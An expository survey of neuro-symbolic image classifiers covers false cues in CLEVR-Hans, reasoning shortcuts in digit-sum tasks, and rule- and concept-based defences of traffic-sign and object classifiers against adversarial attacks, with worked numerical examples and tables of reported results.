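*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduces CLEVR-Hans3, a version of CLEVR whose training images contain false cues that a model can learn instead of the rule defining each class. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his questioner. The dataset has three classes of scene. A scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but the large cube is always grey in the training images and can be any colour in the test images. The second class has a similar false cue, a small sphere that is always metal in training, and the third has none.

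An ordinary network classified 99.6% of images correctly with the false cues present and 70.3% without them. A heatmap is little help in finding the cause, because the cube's shape and its grey colour occupy the same pixels. Stammer and colleagues trained the network to focus on the relevant objects, which a simulated user had marked in the training images, but this raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

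Their concept model lists each object's shape, size, colour and material, and a second neural network uses the list to choose the class. Unlike NS-CL, the model has no readable program. The researchers explain a result with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each entry in the list contributed. The estimate can identify "grey" as a reason, which a heatmap cannot. A user can then mark the entries that should matter, and further training penalises differences between these marks and the model's explanation.

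| Test accuracy | Ordinary network | After feedback | Concept model | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 81.7% | 91.3% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (seven classes) | 84.5% | 89.3% | 91.0% | 95.0% |

The concept model's accuracy also fell sharply on CLEVR-Hans3, from 98.6% with the false cues to 81.7% without them, so using symbols did not prevent the mistake. It did make the fault possible to describe and correct. The gain of almost ten points is probably an upper estimate, because the simulated user supplied the true rule for every class. A real user would have to work out which of the model's reasons were wrong.

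Stammer and colleagues also tried a correction that a person could give in one sentence, that grey should never count as a reason for a classification. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Because the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. A blanket rule can evidently improve accuracy on one class while reducing it on others. The results also varied considerably between training runs.

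### Right sums from wrong digits

In CLEVR-Hans, the symbols were mostly right but the model used them badly. A model can also have correct rules but symbols with the wrong meanings. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), many researchers had assumed that correct rules would force a network to learn correct concepts. A small example in Takemura and Inoue's *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) shows why correct rules don't guarantee this.

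A network has to learn to read handwritten digits from 0 to 4. Nobody tells it which digit an image shows. It sees pairs of images with their sum, and the rule for addition is built in. The training set contains only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two settle how to read 0 and 1. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the values that the network assigns to images of 2, 3 and 4, the other two sums require

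$$a + b = 5, \qquad a + c = 6.$$

With the digits 0 to 4, three readings satisfy both equations.

| Reading | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 |

These wrong readings are called reasoning shortcuts. A network with the first shortcut reads images of a 2 and a 4 as two 3s and answers 6. Its program is visible, its addition and answer are correct, and the digits it read determined the answer. The explanation is therefore faithful to the computation, although both digits in it are wrong. The fault affects the answer only when the network is given a new combination, such as 3 + 4, for which it answers 5.

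Shortcuts do not depend on leakage, because the symbols carry an unintended meaning rather than hidden extra information. Checking the rules cannot reveal this fault, since the training examples satisfy all of them.

The problem also occurs in tasks more realistic than toy sums. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) cites a self-driving benchmark on which a model can predict "stop" correctly while confusing pedestrians with red lights, because both are reasons to stop. This confusion would be harmless until someone reused the two concepts in a vehicle that is allowed to pass red lights, such as an ambulance.

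Shortcuts arise when the training examples supply too few constraints. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a training set that amounts to four equations with five unknowns: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A model that misreads the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 still satisfies all four. A person can list the alternatives in small cases like this one, but *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution.

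A visible program therefore explains how the symbols led to the answer, but someone has to check separately what the symbols mean. Mao and colleagues compared NS-CL's concepts with the true properties of CLEVR's objects and found about 99% agreement. Such agreement is easier to reach on CLEVR than on the digit task, because many CLEVR questions ask directly for a colour or shape. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) provide similar checks for other tasks in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Their suite, rsbench, measures the quality of concepts as well as answers and includes a formal test for possible shortcuts. They call learning good concepts a "far-from-solved problem" for both ordinary and neuro-symbolic networks.

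### What removes the shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to add examples that rule out the wrong readings. In the digit task, the single sum 0 + 2 = 2 is enough in principle, because it determines the reading of 2, and the earlier sums then determine 3 and 4. Takemura and Inoue measured how well several systems read the digits as more sums were added. Their own method, MatLP, gives each possible reading of an image pair its own entry in a matrix of rules.

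| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | Also with 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| MatLP | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The 41.1% in the first column closely matches the score of a shortcut that reads every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrong, since zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images. Adding one sum almost fixed NeurASP's errors. MatLP needed all three added sums, although the other two are logically redundant, so training can miss the correct reading even when it is the only one consistent with the sums.

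The lower two systems had probably not learned the sums at all, though Takemura and Inoue conclude that they struggle to escape their shortcuts. Any reading that fits the four sums gets 0 and 1 right and would score at least 41%. One of the two systems scored 19.1%, the same as giving one digit for every image, and the other scored 0.2%, which is worse than guessing.

Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) found further support for this in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, which tested both systems and a third, Semantic Loss, on a similar task. All three learned a shortcut from addition alone, but they read the digits almost perfectly when the same networks had to solve addition and multiplication together. The four-sum example shows why. If the training set also includes 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, neither shortcut fits, because the first reads 2 × 4 as 3 × 3 and gets 9, while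 the other reads 2 × 3 as 4 × 1 and gets 4.

Systems can also satisfy "if … then" rules without learning what the rules are meant to teach. Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead gave the systems the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A system can satisfy this rule by never recognising an upside-down 9. Semantic Loss did this in every case and NeurASP, which had done so well with the sums, did it 98.8% of the time. Neither identified any of the 6s. MatLP identified 92.3% of them and DeepStochLog, a related system, 97.7%, but on a second set of handwritten digits MatLP identified only 42.4% and DeepStochLog 56.6%. MatLP was the only system in the study that did well on both tasks, and both use small images of digits.

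When suitable extra examples are not available, a designer can change the training, for example by making the network redraw each image from its symbols. That would exclude both shortcuts in the digit example, because each gives two different digits the same symbol, which is not enough information to redraw the right one. Redrawing would not prevent the network from swapping two concepts, such as calling every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian. Labels for some of the concepts can prevent swaps, but they take work to collect and may not suffice. On a task with even and odd digits, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog still used only three digits after training with redrawing and some labels. It learned the right digits when they also rewarded it for using a wider range of symbols.

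More recent methods need only a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes. They classify a new image by its similarity to these prototypes, so a symbol's meaning no longer depends only on the sums. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that this avoided shortcuts on digits, geometric patterns and a driving benchmark, and that answers were often at least as accurate as before. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the prototypes of different concepts are far enough apart, which may be difficult to achieve for concepts that look alike.

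*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes a more modest remedy for cases where the shortcut remains. It trains several concept networks and encourages them to read the same image differently. If one reads an image as 2, another as 3 and another as 4, the system reports low confidence in the digit, even though all of them produce the same sum. This would warn users who can see the program which of its symbols to distrust.

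### Programs written by language models

NS-CL needs a new set of operations for each kind of task and can use only concepts it has learned. VisProg and ViperGPT removed both limits by having a large language model write the program. As Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025) describe in *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, the language model receives a question and writes code that calls existing tools, such as an object detector, a program that outlines objects, or another model that answers questions about images. For the question about red cubes, the code might detect every "red cube" and every "sphere", compare their horizontal positions and count. The method needs no task-specific training and can use any concept its tools recognize.

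The code records which tools ran and in what order, but how much it explains depends on the tools. A reader can fully follow a line that compares two positions. If a line instead sends another model the question "Is this kitchen safe for a child?", the whole judgement happens inside a network that nobody can interpret. Sarkar and colleagues also warn that a right answer can hide wrong intermediate steps, and that results depend on the wording of the prompt and the reliability of the tools.

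Whether programs make answers more accurate seems to depend on the images. Sarkar and colleagues collected published results, but the models were trained on different data, so the scores are only roughly comparable. On CLEVR, a neuro-symbolic predecessor of NS-CL has the best score, 99.8%. On GQA, a set of compositional questions about photographs, a neuro-symbolic model from 2019 reached 63.2%, and LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model from 2023 that answers directly, reached 63.3%. These two scores are practically equal, although Sarkar and colleagues treat GQA as a benchmark that large pretrained models dominate. The scores are also old, and LLaVA-1.5 has several generations of successors.

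### Rules that a vision-language model checks

*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, November 2025) uses language models to write rules for classifying images. Earlier systems of this kind, such as Symbol-LLM, gave the language model only the names of the classes. For basophils, a type of white blood cell, the model produced "presence of allergic response", which is medically relevant but can't be seen in a picture of a cell.

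Concept-RuleNet therefore starts with the images. A vision-language model lists what appears in a sample of training images from each class. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, turns these observations into symbols and combines up to three of them into a rule, for example that a satellite image shows farmland if it contains rows of crops and green areas. It also rates each rule's plausibility, and the system drops rules that score too low. To classify a new image, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each symbol, and the probability of "yes" becomes the symbol's score. Each rule receives the lowest score among its symbols, and each class receives the score of its highest-scoring rule.

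The rules supply only part of the final score. Concept-RuleNet also asks an ordinary vision-language model for the class directly and combines the two:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{direct answer} + \lambda\,\text{rule score},$$

with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the dataset. In one example, the direct answer gives a basophil a probability of 0.48 and another cell type, the eosinophil, 0.52. The basophil's best rule scores 0.95, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ its total is about 0.72, and it wins unless the eosinophil's best rule scores above 0.91.

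This mixture weakens the explanation. Suppose the direct answer gives one class 0.9 and another 0.1, while their rules score 0.6 and 0.8. The first class wins with an average of 0.75 to 0.45, despite its weaker rule. If the system displayed that rule as its reason, it would hide the direct score that decided the result. A faithful display would have to show both scores for both classes.

Concept-RuleNet was on average about five percentage points more accurate than Symbol-LLM across five datasets and three vision-language models. The average gain was largest on skin lesions, at more than ten points, followed by blood cells at about six. It was less than one point on photographs of plants and animals.

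| Dataset and model | Direct answer | With Symbol-LLM | With Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, InstructBLIP | 11.6% | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Skin lesions, LLaVA-1.5 | 9.5% | 30.2% | 47.7% |
| Satellite images, InstructBLIP | 41.3% | 48.0% | 57.3% |
| Plants and animals, LLaVA-1.5 | 58.1% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

The blood-cell dataset has eight classes, so guessing would give about 12.5% accuracy. Reaching 18.1% hardly makes the rules trustworthy, however sensible they sound. The symbol checker is an obvious weak point. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues replaced it with LLaVA-Med, a model trained on medical images, and report that this improved results on both medical datasets. Their tables show that accuracy rose for only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, from 48.7% to 66.3% on skin lesions, and fell for the other five.

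All the vision-language models in these tests date from 2023 or early 2024. Current models recognise far more without help, so the rules might improve their accuracy less. But they might also check symbols more reliably, which would make the rules more useful. A fair test would compare one current model answering directly with the same model checking symbols for a program or rule, on photographs that people have labelled with the correct concepts.

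## Checking traffic signs with logical rules and text

Logical rules can also check a classifier's answer instead of producing it. Traffic signs suit this because regulations fix their shapes, colours and wording. Among the 12 German signs in the main experiments, only the stop sign is an octagon. If an attack makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign but separate detectors still find an octagon and the word STOP, the system can use the contradiction to correct or reject the label. This works only if the attack leaves enough of the detectors unaffected, which was largely assumed in the first tests.

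### One sign and two attacks

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system called KEMLP. It consists of a main classifier, several detectors for colour, shape and content, and two kinds of rules. A permissive rule leads from the evidence to the sign (an octagon means a stop sign). A preventative rule leads from the sign to the evidence (a speed limit sign is a circle). For each possible label $o$, KEMLP adds up the weights $w_k$ of the rules that the label satisfies and converts the totals into probabilities. Apart from a constant for each label, the formula is

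$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(o)\Big),$$

where $f_k(o)$ is 1 if the label satisfies rule $k$ and 0 if it breaks it. An if-then rule counts as satisfied whenever its "if" part is false, so the label "stop sign" always satisfies the rule about speed limits.

The following example uses invented weights. In both attacks, the main classifier wrongly outputs "speed limit". In the first, the detectors still work. In the second, the shape detector outputs a circle instead of an octagon.

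| Rule | Weight | First attack: stop | First attack: speed limit | Second attack: stop | Second attack: speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label matches the main classifier's | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| An octagon means a stop sign | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The word STOP means a stop sign | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A speed limit sign is a circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **5** | **3** | **5** | **6** |

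The rules correct the first attack, and the stop sign gets a probability of 88%. After the second attack, the speed limit sign gets the highest probability, 73%, although the word detector still detects STOP.

A heavier weight on the word STOP would correct the second case, but it would also make KEMLP misclassify an unaltered speed limit sign on which the word detector reports STOP by mistake. In both cases, the main classifier answers "speed limit", the shape detector reports a circle and the word detector reports STOP, so no choice of weights can get both signs right. KEMLP learns its weights from training images, and the designer has to assume a balance between clean and attacked images.

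### Accuracy with and without the rules

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on small images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). The table shows results for clean images and for attacks that change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Main classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, with KEMLP | Attacked, alone | Attacked, with KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.4% | 98.3% | 43.1% | 71.8% |
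| Adversarial training, 8 steps | 93.7% | 96.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial training, 32 steps | 74.7% | 91.5% | 65.6% | 83.2% |

With ordinary training, adding the rules gave the same accuracy under attack as adversarial training at 8 steps did without them, and reduced accuracy on clean signs much less. KEMLP never rejects an image, but it lowers the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy by 1.1 points. For the adversarially trained classifiers, the detectors restored some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost.

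The gains were larger against stickers on stop signs, where accuracy rose from 5% to 87.5%. Every accuracy on clean or attacked images in that test is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used only about 40 images. The benefit under natural changes ranged from two percentage points in fog to 15 for altered contrast.

In the attacks in the table, the attacker had full access to the main classifier but did not target the detectors. These attacks match the first one in the example, so the results show that the rules can correct a mistake in one component. Gürel and colleagues also ran attacks without access to the weights, some of which used a network trained to imitate the whole pipeline. Those attacks take the rules into account, but an attacker with the gradients of every detector would have a stronger method.

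They also varied the assumed balance of clean and attacked images, using separate values for stickers, digital attacks and natural changes. A designer could do this only by knowing in advance which of these to expect. In a further test that used an even balance for 46 attacks and corruptions, KEMLP still outperformed the other classifiers.

### When the theory promises a gain

Gürel and colleagues prove a condition under which adding the rules must improve accuracy over a mixture of clean and attacked images. It is easiest to read when there are $n$ permissive and $n$ preventative detectors, all equally good. Let $t$ be the probability that a detector correctly supports the true answer, and $u$ the probability that it wrongly supports the false one. The main classifier has accuracy $a$ overall and $a_D$ on one type of image, clean or attacked. KEMLP beats it if

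$$\frac{a_D - \tfrac12 + n(t-u)}{n+1} > \sqrt{\frac{4}{n+1}\ln\frac{1}{1-a}}$$

for both types of image.

Suppose the attacker alters half the images, and the main classifier gets all of those wrong and all the others right. Detectors with $t = 0.9$ and $u = 0.1$ then meet the condition once there are seven of each kind. This threshold is cautious, since a second result for the same situation guarantees an accuracy of at least $1 - e^{-2n(t-u)^2}$, which is 92% with only two of each kind.

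Both results assume that the detectors make their errors independently, given the true label and whether the image is clean or attacked. An attack on several detectors at once breaks that assumption and also lowers $t$ and raises $u$. If $t - u$ shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, the guarantee for two detectors of each kind falls from 92% to 15%, even if their errors remain independent. The theorem's guarantee is therefore useful only if the detectors themselves are hard to fool.

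### Guarantees for the whole pipeline

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to more rules in *CARE* and added guarantees. For the 12 German signs, they trained 20 detectors and wrote 58 rules, including some that link attributes to each other, such as "an octagon is a polygon". The rules can revise the attributes as well as the label. Exact calculation becomes infeasible with many rules because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, so CARE approximates it with a neural network. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the number of rules.

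The guarantees come from applying randomized smoothing to the whole pipeline, so they cover even attacks that target all the detectors and rules together, up to a given size of change to the image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with such a guarantee.

| Dataset and size of change | Best method without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 0.2 | 95.3% | 96.7% |
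| Traffic signs, 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Traffic signs, 1.0 | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Animals, 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |

The sizes are Euclidean lengths. A change of length 0.4, spread evenly over a small sign image, moves each colour value by fewer than two steps out of 255. CARE's lead over the best rival on traffic signs was at most 1.4 points at any size. It was at least as accurate as the others on unaltered signs, and like KEMLP it does not reject images.

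The gain was much larger on animals, with 50 species, 85 attributes and 1,590 rules. At length 2.0, certified accuracy rose from 29% with 10 detectors to 61% with all of them. Combining several ordinary classifiers brought little improvement. However, the dataset assigns attributes to whole species, so every photograph of a fox has the label "brown". As with the majority-vote labels for birds, a detector can do well by recognising the species instead of the attribute. The guarantee would still hold, but the attributes would be poor explanations.

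Zhang, Li and colleagues also ran actual attacks. Most targeted the main classifier alone, and an appendix covers attacks that also target the attributes. On a third dataset, of five-letter words, CARE read 63% of the words correctly when the attack made changes of length 1.2 and targeted the main classifier, but it had a guarantee for only 18%. An attack on all the detectors could lower accuracy to anywhere between those two figures.

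### How a correct rule can spread an error

The two systems treat rules as evidence that other evidence can outweigh, whereas *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) considers a rule that the output must always satisfy. A network reads two handwritten digits, each from 1 to 4, and the rule requires them to add up to 5. The images show a 1 and a 4. The network gives the first image a 90% probability of being a 1 and 10% of being a 2. The second image is so unclear that all four digits get about 25%, with the 4 very slightly ahead.

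Without the rule, the system picks the most likely digit for each image and gets both right. With the rule, which requires the digits to add up to 5, it gives the same answer much more confidently, because a 1 can only be paired with a 4. An attacker then alters the first image so that the probabilities of 1 and 2 swap, and 2 now has 90%. The system without the rule answers 2 and 4, getting one digit wrong. The system with the rule has to pair the 2 with a 3, so it gets both digits wrong, with about 90% confidence, even though the attacker altered only one image.

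The rule is true and the final answer obeys it, so checking the answer against the rule does not reveal the error. A sign reader could fail in the same way if its shape detector were fooled and the wrong shape determined the label, which then determined the remaining attributes. Teso adds that an attacker who knows the rules might use them to find the smallest change that produces a chosen output. He recommends making the whole model robust because securing one network is not enough.

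The example depends on the second image being unclear. If the network had given 4 a probability of 90% for that image and the other digits 3.3% each, the pair 1 and 4 would have scored 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 after the attack, compared with 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.03 for 2 and 3. The rule would then have corrected the attack, with 75% confidence. The same rule can repair an error or spread it, depending on whether the attacked evidence is weaker or stronger than the rest. Teso's argument uses a constructed case, without an experiment, but it is enough to show that true rules can do harm.

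### Neural probabilistic circuits

Weixin Chen and Han Zhao tried to make the reasoning tolerate wrong attributes. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, from September 2025, starts from an existing model, the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC). A neural network first assigns probabilities to the values of each attribute, such as red or blue for colour. A probabilistic circuit, a structure of sums and products learned from data, then supplies the probability of each class for every combination of attributes. The prediction is an average over all combinations $a = (a_1, \dots, a_K)$:

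$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(a_k \mid x)\Big)\, P(y \mid a).$$

The first theorem states that an attack on the image cannot change the class probabilities by more than it changes the attribute probabilities, with changes measured as total variation distance. The circuit therefore adds no weakness, whereas a linear layer on raw concept scores can magnify small shifts. The same bound would hold for any fixed table that converts attribute combinations into class probabilities. The circuit does not make the attributes themselves harder to change.

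The robust version, RNPC, keeps the trained parts and changes only how it combines them. It works like an error-correcting code. Each class has its usual combinations of attributes, and RNPC also counts toward the class any unfamiliar combination that differs from one of these in at most $r$ attributes. If every two classes differ in at least $d$ attributes, then $r$ is $(d-1)/2$, rounded down, so that no combination can belong to two classes.

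Suppose a no-entry sign is "red, circle, slash" and the only other sign is "blue, square, arrow". They differ in three attributes, so $r = 1$. An attack on the colour reduces the probability of "red" to 10%, while "circle" and "slash" keep 90% each. The correct combination then gets only 8%. Most of the rest goes to "blue, circle, slash", which never occurred in training, so an NPC may assign it to either class. RNPC counts every combination with at least two of the no-entry sign's attributes, which gives that sign 83% and corrects the error. If the attack also reduces "circle" to 10%, the wrong sign gets 83%, and RNPC makes a confident mistake.

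A second theorem gives upper bounds on how far an attack can move each model's predictions. It assumes that the attribute network is randomised and satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much small changes to the input can affect its output. For four attributes with five values each, the bound for NPC is more than 300 times the bound for RNPC. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual difference on a given dataset can be much smaller.

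Chen and Zhao measured this on four datasets, using the gradient attack PGD against one attribute at a time.

| Dataset | Result under attack |
|---|---|
| Sums of three digits | RNPC up to 45 points ahead of the best rival |
| Sums of five digits | At the largest change, RNPC above 80%, NPC below 40% |
| Synthetic faces | RNPC and NPC almost equal, both robust |
| Traffic signs | RNPC and NPC similar, with a lead over other concept models that fades as attacks grow |

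They also report that RNPC is more robust than other concept models to the Carlini–Wagner attack and to a version of PGD that limits the Euclidean length of the change to the image. All the models were about 99% accurate or better on clean images, and RNPC does not reject any.

The traffic signs did worse because their attributes were linked. Every diamond in the training set was white, for example, so the network could use the shape to judge the colour. An attack on one attribute then damaged others too, and RNPC could correct only one. The argument for concept-based robustness requires that detectors don't fail together, and this result is direct evidence that they can. Adversarial training of the attribute network reduced the spread of damage between attributes and improved both NPC and RNPC.

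The datasets also favour RNPC. Chen and Zhao kept only attribute combinations that differed enough from one another, in at least three attributes for the traffic signs. Real speed limit signs for 50 and 80 have the same colour and shape and differ only in the number. With such a pair in the dataset, $d = 1$ and $r = 0$, so RNPC could not correct any errors.

The attacks had full access to the attribute network and targeted its predictions, which is a harder test than attacking a separate main classifier. However, they did not target the final class. An adaptive attacker would choose wrong attribute values that match another sign's combination, rather than just any wrong values.

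### Searching for broken rules

A developer can also use rules to look for faults before an attacker does. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for small changes to an image that make a network contradict a rule. They attach simple detectors for concepts such as "red" and "octagonal" to the inner layers of a trained network and leave the network itself unchanged. For the rule that red and octagonal implies a stop sign, the search tries to raise

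$$P(\text{red}) \times P(\text{octagonal}) \times \big(1 - P(\text{stop sign})\big).$$

This is one of several ways to turn a logical rule into a smooth function that an ordinary gradient attack can optimize. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.95), or about 0.04. If the search lowers the last probability to 0.1 without affecting the others, the product rises to about 0.73, and the network classifies the sign as a red octagon but not a stop sign.

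An ordinary attack might cause the same wrong label by making the network miss the colour. This search rules out such cases, so it isolates failures in the link between the concepts and the label. It can also find an image that the network still labels as a stop sign even though it no longer detects an octagon. In a standard attack, that image would count as a success for the network because the label is still correct.

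Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the outputs that break such a rule are a subset of those an ordinary attack accepts. They hypothesise that training on the images that produce these outputs would improve both robustness and consistency, but their position paper describes work in progress. Because the method finds faults and is not a defence, there is no adaptive attack to test it against and no rate of wrongly rejected images. A network that passes could still be vulnerable to an attack that changes the concepts and the label consistently, because such an attack breaks no rule. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic that connects them.

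### A second opinion from text

Each new set of classes requires new rules and detectors. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, avoid this work by using CLIP to check the classifier's label. Their defence, Multi-Shield, compares the image with a short text for each class, such as "Picture of a parrot", and finds the best match. The system returns the classifier's label if it matches this class, and otherwise gives no answer. The user then learns that the two models' labels differ, but not which feature of the image caused the difference.

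The tests of Multi-Shield used everyday photographs, not traffic signs, and attacked them using AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255. A further test gave the attacker full knowledge of CLIP and the rejection rule, so the attack had to make the classifier and CLIP agree on the same wrong label. In the next table, the defence succeeds on an attacked image if the system labels it correctly or rejects it. The last column gives the percentage of all clean images that Multi-Shield rejected even though the classifier had labelled them correctly.

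| Dataset and classifier | Attacked, no defence | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Clean images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 66.8% | 93.3% | 69.6% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 10.3% | 88.7% | 17.4% | 7.1% |
| Caltech-101, ordinary | 0.3% | 97.1% | 71.3% | 6.7% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets, ordinary | 1.1% | 94.8% | 28.4% | 3.5% |

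The defence looks almost complete against the ordinary attack, but the adaptive attack removes most of the benefit in four of the five rows. For classifiers that already had adversarial training, Multi-Shield added an average of about three points on CIFAR-10 and between four and seven on ImageNet. Checking the classifier against CLIP evidently makes an attack harder, but CLIP is itself easy to fool, and Villani and colleagues suggest adversarially training it as a next step.

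The success rates also count rejections as successes. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, all of the 91.8% were rejections, so an attacker could still stop the system from recognising anything. That may be acceptable for a photo archive, but a car whose system rejects an image of a stop sign still has to decide whether to brake.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. On ImageNet, Multi-Shield wrongly rejected 7 to 8% of clean images, although Villani and colleagues give an average of 6% in their text. If a sign reader wrongly rejected only 2%, the rate seen on CIFAR-10, and one sign in 10,000 had been tampered with, it would reject about 200 genuine signs for every altered one it caught.

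## Recognising objects by their parts and 3D shape

A mug and a bucket both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, and people tell them apart partly by where the handle sits. In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman argued that people recognise most objects by dividing them into simple solid parts, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, and identifying them from the parts and their arrangement. His theory, recognition by components, describes human vision, but it also suggests a way to make classifiers harder to fool. Regulations fix the outline of a traffic sign exactly, so a traffic-sign checker can rely on it. Birds and cars have no such outline, but a bird's head is always attached to its torso, and faint noise in a photograph shouldn't change how those parts are arranged.

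Researchers have used geometry in two ways. Some train networks to outline an object's parts and defend those networks against attackers. Others match a photograph to a simple 3D model of each class, mainly to cope with unusual viewpoints and hidden parts.

### Parts that have to touch

In *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) built ROCK, a classifier based directly on Biederman's theory. ROCK first divides the image into a 28 by 28 grid. A segmentation network, which labels regions of an image instead of the whole, gives each cell a probability for the background and for every part of every category, such as "bird head" or "cat leg".

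ROCK then considers one category at a time. For "bird", it marks the cells where bird parts are together more probable than the background and gives each the most probable bird part. It keeps only the largest connected patch of each part, because small stray patches are usually mistakes. Finally, it checks hand-written rules about which parts should touch, for example that a bird's torso connects to its head and its legs. The score for category $c$ is

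$$S_c = \frac{\sum_r N_r\, m_r\, P_r}{\sum_r N_r},$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if the two parts in rule $r$ touch and 0 otherwise, $P_r$ adds up the network's confidence over the cells of both parts, and $N_r$ counts how often the two parts touch in the training images. The category with the highest score wins.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a bird, and the network still finds a bird's torso and legs, which touch and have a total confidence of 50. It also finds a cat's head and a cat's leg, with a total of 54, but no cat's torso. A system that only added up confidence would answer "cat". In ROCK, the cat's parts satisfy no rule and score 0. If the bird's rules have counts of 900 for head and torso, 600 for torso and legs, and 500 for torso and tail, the bird scores 600 × 50 / 2,000 = 15 and wins. To change the answer, the attacker would have to create a cat's torso next to the head.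 (The numbers are invented.)

The rules check only whether parts touch, so a bird with its head attached to the wrong end of its torso would satisfy them. *A Dual-hierarchy Semantic Graph for Robust Object Recognition* (Weiss, 2019) notes that a square and a rectangle have the same parts and differ only in the geometric relations between them. Many animals pose the same problem, since the head, body, feet and tail connect in much the same way in a wolf and a fox.

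ROCK can still tell such animals apart because its parts are specific to a category, such as "fox head" or "wolf head". But a network that chooses between those labels has already recognised the animal, so if it mistakes the animal, its part labels may all be wrong together. Some ECOLE models similarly reported a fin because they had recognised a fish.

### ROCK under attack

The researchers needed images with labelled parts, so they adapted two existing collections. One has 8,609 images in 10 categories and the other has 20,509 images in 125 categories. In a third dataset, the only task is to tell whether an image shows a face or a body. The table compares ROCK with an ordinary network that has the same layers, both tested with AutoAttack. Attack sizes are given in brightness steps out of 255.

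| Categories, training and attack size | Ordinary, clean | ROCK, clean | Ordinary, attacked | ROCK, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, normal training, 1 step | 80.0% | 80.7% | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| 125, normal training, 1 step | 66.3% | 66.7% | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| 10, adversarial training, 8 steps | 72.4% | 73.4% | 25.1% | 31.7% |
| 125, adversarial training, 8 steps | 53.5% | 54.5% | 9.7% | 17.3% |

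Using parts made the network more robust without reducing its clean accuracy, but it does not replace adversarial training. Without that training, a change of two steps reduced ROCK's accuracy to 5.7% on the 10 categories. The lower two rows use the most elaborate of four training methods. With the simplest, ROCK led by only about 1.4 points on each dataset.

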